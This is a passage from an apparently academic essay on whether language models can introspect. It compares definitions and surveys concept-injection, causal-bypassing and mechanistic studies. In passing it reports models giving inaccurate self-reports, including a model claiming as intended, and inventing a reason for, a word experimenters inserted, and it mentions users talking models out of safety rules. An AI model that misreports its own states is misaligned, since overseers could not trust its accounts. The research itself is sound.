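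Immunity also differs from the greater reliability that Song and colleagues require. The person with the toothache cannot be wrong about whose pain it is, but a dentist may be better at telling whether it comes from the tooth or the gum.

### Public evidence, hidden text and repeated sampling

The simplest reply to the objection is that a judgment based on public evidence can still count as introspection. If people identify their own states by the methods they use on others, then the anxious writer is doing what everyone does, but in a slow and artificial way. A defender of the inferential account can also explain why the example feels wrong. Comșa and Shanahan say that such accounts "downgrade" privileged access rather than abolish it. People usually have more evidence about themselves than others do, including an inner monologue that nobody else hears, but Zakharova's writer has to ignore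 all of that and use only the page.

Kammerer and Frankish expressly count people who apply an everyday theory of mind to themselves as introspecting. They exclude scientists who study themselves through behavioural data or brain scans, because these methods are slow. Zakharova takes the exclusion to mean that inference from one's own past behaviour should not count, which would help the critics. But a model that judges its temperature halfway through a response could use that judgement in the rest of it, for instance by choosing plainer words. To meet Kammerer and Frankish's definition, the model's report would still have to concern a mental state, but it could rest on public evidence.

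Comșa and Shanahan also point out that the model's text need not be public. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o-series, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 write out a chain of thought before they answer, and a developer can hide it from the user. A model could write its sample sentence there, reason about it, and show only the verdict. The user would then have no sentence to judge, much as other people can't hear a person's inner monologue.

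Song and colleagues answer that hiding the text changes nothing, because the model would still be doing what any reader of that text could do. This is a fair point about the process, but it fits poorly with their definition, which compares the model with a third party who has no special knowledge. A user who cannot see the hidden text has no equally reliable process, so the model would seem to meet the definition. Song and colleagues could reply that the text is available in principle. But so are the model's activations, and they want access to activations to count. They therefore need a reason to treat the two differently. One possible reason is that any competent reader can use text as it stands, while an outsider has to do further work to interpret activations.

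Hiding the text would be a stronger reply to Zakharova's objection. If the model alone could write in its hidden reasoning, any text there would be its own, and its judgements would have the same factual immunity that Shoemaker attributed to memory. They would lose that immunity if developers altered the hidden text.

The objection applies even more directly to the proposal to measure uncertainty by repeated sampling, in which a model compares several of its own answers to one question. Comșa and Shanahan take the method from Lin and colleagues, who designed it for "black-box" models, which a researcher can query but not look inside. Anyone who can send the model the same question ten times will get the same spread of answers with about the same amount of computation. The model's report would therefore be introspective under the lightweight criterion but not under Song and colleagues' definition.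 A model that could read its uncertainty from its own activations in a single run would fit their definition better, because an outsider would need ten runs to learn the same thing.

### Do models know anything about themselves that others don't?

Some models predict their own behaviour better than other models can. In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models to predict properties of their own responses to hypothetical prompts. They then trained a second model on records of the first model's actual behaviour. Despite this training, the second model predicted the first model's behaviour less accurately than the first model did, although Comșa and Shanahan note that the effect was small and held only for short tasks. *Me, Myself, and π* reports a similar advantage for frontier models over their peers.

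Such comparisons depend on which outsider is chosen, since a very different model may predict badly simply because it is different. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Song, Hu and Mahowald therefore controlled for how similar two models' internal predictions were. They asked models for judgements about language, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of similar models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence on privileged access mixed.

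Factual recall looks like a more promising place than temperature to look for access that others lack. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) reports that, on factual questions where models disagree, a model's own internal representations predict whether it will answer correctly better than another model's do, but that there is no such advantage in mathematics. The factual advantage makes sense if models differ in which facts they have stored. The result establishes that the private information exists, but not that a model can put it into words.

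Aoki and colleagues tried to remove all public clues. They told four open models, from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families, to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns while raising an unexplained score. A classifier computed the score from the model's activations, based on, for example, how positive the sentiment was. An observer who saw only the text could not tell what the score measured. The models showed no reliable control over it. Some effects were statistically significant but small, and they varied across models and datasets. On the sentiment data, positivity rose even when the scores were random. The experiment tested whether models could change an internal state, which is harder than reporting one, so it doesn't settle whether they could have reported it.

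Lederman and Mahowald, two of Song's co-authors, have since accepted that at least some models have privileged access. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), they credit Lindsey with demonstrating it by concept injection, in which an experimenter adds the activation pattern of a known concept to a model's activations and asks whether the model notices. An outsider is at a real disadvantage here because the experimenter's change doesn't appear in the prompt.

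Singh and colleagues think that even this would not be enough for introspection in the strong sense of inner monitoring. A model uses its hidden states to classify a film review as positive, but nobody concludes that it has introspected on them. A task that depends on hidden states may put outsiders at a disadvantage while requiring only ordinary processing from the model. They think the strong sense requires privileged access, but they also want evidence from inside the network of a second process that monitors the first. They call the inferential sense that Comșa and Shanahan adopted "comparatively cheap to satisfy".

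## Which causal routes from state to report should count

Comșa and Shanahan require a causal process that links the internal state to the report, but they do not say what kind. Philosophers call this the problem of deviant causal chains when it arises in other subjects: a cause produces the right result in the wrong way. In Donald Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His wish caused the fall, but he did not drop the man on purpose.

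Deviant causal chains are easy to construct for language models too. Suppose a company adds a program that reads a chatbot's activations. Whenever they resemble the activations that usually precede a refusal, the program begins the reply with the prewritten sentence "I am inclined to refuse this". The sentence is accurate and the state it describes caused it, yet the chatbot doesn't seem to have noticed anything about itself. Comșa and Shanahan could answer that the program is not part of the LLM. But they treat sampling temperature as an internal state, which requires counting some of the software around the network as part of the LLM.

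### Lindsey's four conditions

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic says much more about the route in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. For him, a model demonstrates introspective awareness if it describes some aspect of its internal state and the description meets four conditions:

1. Accuracy: the description is true.
2. Grounding: if the state had been different, the description would have changed accordingly.
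3. Internality: the state's influence on the description does not pass through text the model has already produced.
4. Metacognitive representation: the network registers the fact about its own state before or while it writes the description, and does not merely turn the state into words.

The internality condition excludes a model that infers from its own odd recent replies that a user has talked it out of its safety rules. To explain the fourth condition, Lindsey imagines an experimenter who stimulates the part of a network that makes it say "love" and asks what it is thinking about. The model begins in the usual way, with "I am thinking about", and the stimulation then makes it say "love". The sentence is true, but no part of the network had recognised the state before the model produced the word.

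Lindsey considers Comșa and Shanahan's definition similar to his grounding condition, but objects that it allows a model to introspect by reading its own transcript. Grounding is stricter than their wording because it requires the description to vary with the state. Gemini's judgments about its temperature had some grounding, since they tended to change with the setting, but they do not meet his internality condition.

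The stock sentence about refusing is harder to exclude. It is accurate, it would not have appeared if the activations had been different, and the causal route from state to report does not pass through earlier text. Only the fourth condition gives a reason to reject it, and Lindsey acknowledges that his experiments provide only indirect evidence for that condition.

### Injecting a concept

Lindsey's main experiment changes an internal state directly and looks for a change in the report. To obtain a pattern for "bread", he records a model's activations just before it answers the request "Tell me about bread", and subtracts the average for other words. The result is a list of numbers, or vector, v. He then explains to the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its network, and asks whether it detects one and what it is about. From just before the question until the end of the reply,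 he adds the vector to the activations at one layer, meaning one of the network's successive stages of computation:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activations at that layer and α is the strength of the injection. He adds nothing on control trials. Another model grades the replies and counts one as a success only if it is coherent, reports an injected thought, names the right concept, and reports the injection before mentioning the concept. The last requirement protects internality, because a model that had already started writing about bread could infer the injection from its own text.

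In the results Lindsey first published in October 2025, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best among the Claude models he tested. They succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, roughly two thirds of the way through the network. Anthropic's released models reported no injections in 100 control trials. Injections did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions.

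Most trials still failed. After Lindsey injected "ocean", Opus 4.1 once denied detecting anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". Stronger injections could make the concept dominate the reply. The results also depended heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept.

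In another experiment, Lindsey showed Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but wrote the model's answer himself, for example "bread". When he asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually answered that the word was an accident. He then added the "bread" vector to the activations on the earlier sentence, and the model more often said it had meant the word and made up a reason. Adding the vector for an unrelated concept had less effect, and adding the matching vector after the word had appeared did not work.

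The text was the same with and without the injection, so the difference came from the earlier activations. Opus 4.1 apparently compares a word in its answer with what it had been about to say. But when it claims the word as its own, it is wrong, because Lindsey wrote it. The claim is therefore not introspective under either definition, although it reveals a causal route that could also produce true reports.

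### Causal bypassing

An experimenter who changes a state and gets the right report has not yet shown that the state produced the report. The path should run like this:

intervention → state → report

The intervention could instead affect the state and the report separately. Morris and Plunkett called this causal bypassing in 2025, as Macar, Yang and colleagues recount in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). For example, training a model on examples of risky choices might make it choose riskily and also, by a separate path, teach it to say "I like risk". The model could then keep saying so even if its choices later became cautious.

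In Lindsey's experiment, the model's ability to name the injected concept is weak evidence of introspection, because a vector for bread makes a model likely to write "bread" whatever the question. Morris and Plunkett thought that the model's "yes" when asked whether it detected an injection was much stronger evidence, since bread has nothing to do with the idea of having received one.

A counterexample from online discussion of the experiment imagines a playwright who has bet that she can work a certain animal into her play. In one scene, a surgeon stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether he feels anything. The playwright makes the patient say yes so that he can then describe the animal. She chooses that answer because of the bet, without having detected anything in anyone's brain. Injecting the concept of bread might likewise push the model towards a "yes" because that answer leads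 naturally to talk of bread.

Lindsey tested this with a prompt that invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected no injection. The model could now answer "no" and still talk about bread, yet Opus 4.1 detected injections in 18 per cent of 50 trials. That is only nine detections, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 10 and 31 per cent. Macar and colleagues, who include Lindsey, used a prompt that promised a reward for detection and a penalty for mentioning any concept. This removed the incentive to claim a detection as a pretext for mentioning the concept. Two open-weight models, Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B, still detected some injections and raised no false alarms.

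### Tracing the route through the network

Macar and colleagues also looked for the path inside Gemma3-27B. They found "gate" features, patterns of activity that push the answer towards "No" and are most active when there is no injection. An injection activates many other features in the layers just after it, and each of these helps a little to suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the gates to their no-injection values during injection trials, the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. Naming the concept depended mostly on other mechanisms in later layers.

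Gemma learned to distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one only in post-training. Before post-training, it said yes in about 40 per cent of both. Post-training also seems to suppress reports. After the researchers removed a direction in the activations responsible for refusals, detection at a lower injection strength rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. A model's "no" is therefore poor evidence that it didn't register the injection.

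Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, designed a test that makes bypassing harder still. Their prompt contains ten labelled words. The researchers inject a concept at one of them, or at none, and the model has to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". They read the answer from the scores for the first token, before the model has written anything. These are the averages over six sets of labels:

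| Model | Correct position after an injection | Correct "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Random guessing among the ten positions would be right 10 per cent of the time. The researchers kept only concepts that had worked well in preliminary runs, so the rates are not typical of all injections. But a push towards "bread" does not explain why a model answers "6" when the injection is at the word labelled 6.

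Zou and colleagues traced these answers to attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information between positions in the text. One set of 32 heads influenced whether a model reported any position, and one or two later heads influenced which position it reported. The researchers then replaced the first set's outputs with those from an injection at one position, and the later heads' outputs with those from an injection at another. The models named the position used for the later heads in 38 to 40 per cent of trials and the other position in under 5 per cent. The state therefore affects the content of the report in some detail, through a route that stays inside the network.

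Injected concepts are artificial states. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied something closer to ordinary learning. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose products for 100 fictional characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Each character had random weights for five attributes, such as noise and price, and the model saw example choices but never the weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model to state each character's weights.

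Early in training, the model's choices followed the intended weights closely (a correlation of 0.82), but the weights it stated matched its choices poorly (0.25). The correlation between stated weights and choices later rose to 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report. The researchers then made 32 pairs of models, each with one faithful and one unfaithful reporter, and measured how much choosing and reporting relied on the same parts of the added training. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the faithful models averaged 0.34 and the unfaithful ones 0.08.

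Atkinson and colleagues count a shared cause of report and behaviour as evidence of grounding. Whether a shared cause is enough depends on what the report describes. If it describes a stored preference, that preference produces both the choices and the report, so the report is caused by the thing it describes. But if it describes how the model reached one choice, the report and the choice may be separate effects of the same preference. In that case, the model would give the same report even if it had reached the choice in some other way.

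### What does the model detect?

On an injection trial, someone has altered the model's activations and the activations are also unusual, so a "yes" could be a response to either fact. Singh and colleagues separated the two with a "gaslight" prompt, which tells the model that it is obsessed with some concept but doesn't otherwise alter its activations. They report that four open-weight models often mistook such prompts for injections. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had reproduced Claude's pattern of some detections and very few false alarms, but both also reported injections after gaslight prompts. When the researchers added a separate answer option for a manipulated prompt, Llama did about as well as chance and Qwen strongly favoured the answer that nothing had happened.

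This is good evidence that these models do not detect injections specifically, but they may still detect that something inside them is unusual. A strange prompt also changes the activations, so the report "something is unusual" could be accurate and grounded after either a strange prompt or an injection, while "someone injected a thought" is accurate only after an injection. Singh and colleagues themselves say that a genuine monitor could represent a state without representing where it came from.

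Lederman and Mahowald also found that models detect injected concepts more often than they identify them. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layers, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 per cent of usable replies and Llama in 31.7 per cent, but neither named the right concept in more than 14 per cent at any layer. "Apple" made up 74.8 per cent of Qwen's wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common one. When the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply, it detected almost as many injections but mentioned the right concept much less often, especially after injections in later layers.

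Some of the detections may only reflect a tendency to say yes. At many layers, Qwen was just as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at a layer where it said yes more often about its own injections than to any control question, it said in 29 per cent of trials that it felt as though it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald still conclude from the higher rate at such layers that it detects something.

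A reply such as "Yes, I detect an injected thought, and it is about apples" should count as two self-reports. The first can satisfy the lightweight criterion while the second fails because it is inaccurate. If the model correctly says "bread" instead, the second also satisfies the criterion, even if the injection simply made the model say the word, as in Lindsey's example of "love".

Singh and colleagues require that a second process monitor the first, which would exclude a direct push from state to report. Their example of a system that fails this condition is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could be highly reliable, and its route need not pass through any text, but it responds to size without monitoring the activations as such. Better evidence of monitoring would be an internal signal that responds to many kinds of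 abnormality, or one that the model uses to decide when to hedge its answers. They do not have a direct test for the condition.

Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal anomaly counts as introspection under Lindsey's conditions if the report is grounded, internal and not a direct translation of the change. Comșa and Shanahan do not need to take a side, because Singh and colleagues criticize claims of a dedicated inner monitor, not the inferential view. If the size rule were part of an LLM, it would pass the lightweight criterion as easily as a command that prints a program's settings.

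### Comparing each word with the model's own prediction

Lindsey's internality condition is hardest to apply to a hypothetical model that estimates its temperature from its own predictions instead of from the style of its text. If the model could access the scores it had given the candidates for each token, it could check how often the sampling software had chosen a candidate other than the highest-scoring one.

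Suppose that for ten tokens in a row there were three candidates with scores of 2, 1 and 0, as in the earlier table of probabilities. The software picked the favourite six times, the second candidate three times and the third once. To compare temperatures of 1.5 and 0.5, the model divides the probability of this sequence at the higher setting by its probability at the lower one:

(0.563/0.867)⁶ × (0.289/0.117)³ × (0.148/0.016) ≈ 10

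The sequence is about ten times as probable at a temperature of 1.5, so the model should answer HIGH even if the sentence looks plain. A request for a "crazy" sentence would no longer mislead the model, because the request would already have raised the scores of odd words.

Someone who has only the text cannot do this calculation, because the scores do not appear there. Anyone with the text and the network's weights could compute them, so the model's only advantage is that it has already done so. Song and colleagues define introspection by reliability for a given amount of computation, and the report might well meet their test, as long as the third party is not allowed to run a copy of the model.

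Existing models might be able to make a rough comparison of this kind. Opus 4.1 seems to check a word against its earlier expectations, and Lindsey suggests that certain attention heads could do this. But an attention head can read only what the layers before it computed at earlier positions, so it cannot read the final scores. GPT-4o and the other models that Song and colleagues tested judged their temperature no better than chance, so they probably made little use of any such comparison.

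Lindsey states internality in two ways, which give different answers here. He first says that the state's influence must not run through the model's sampled output. This would rule out every report of temperature, because temperature can reach the network only through that output. He also says that a report does not demonstrate introspective awareness if one could infer it from the earlier output. This second version does not rule out the report in this case, because the calculation needs the scores as well as the output. The disowned word does not raise this difficulty. The word is in the output, but the relevant state is the model's earlier expectation, which reaches the report inside the network.

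An objection in the online discussion *Introspection in LLMs* supports the second wording. The objector opposes a proposal to limit introspection to a single run of the network, before any new token feeds back into it, because a single run leaves room for very little thought and people face no such limit. The objector agrees that direct knowledge is hard to tell apart from inference once the model has begun to write, but attributes this to the available methods of measurement. Under the second wording, a temperature report could count as introspective if it used the model's own predictions. Gemini's report could not, because it used only the style of its sentence. The lightweight criterion accepts both reports if they are accurate.
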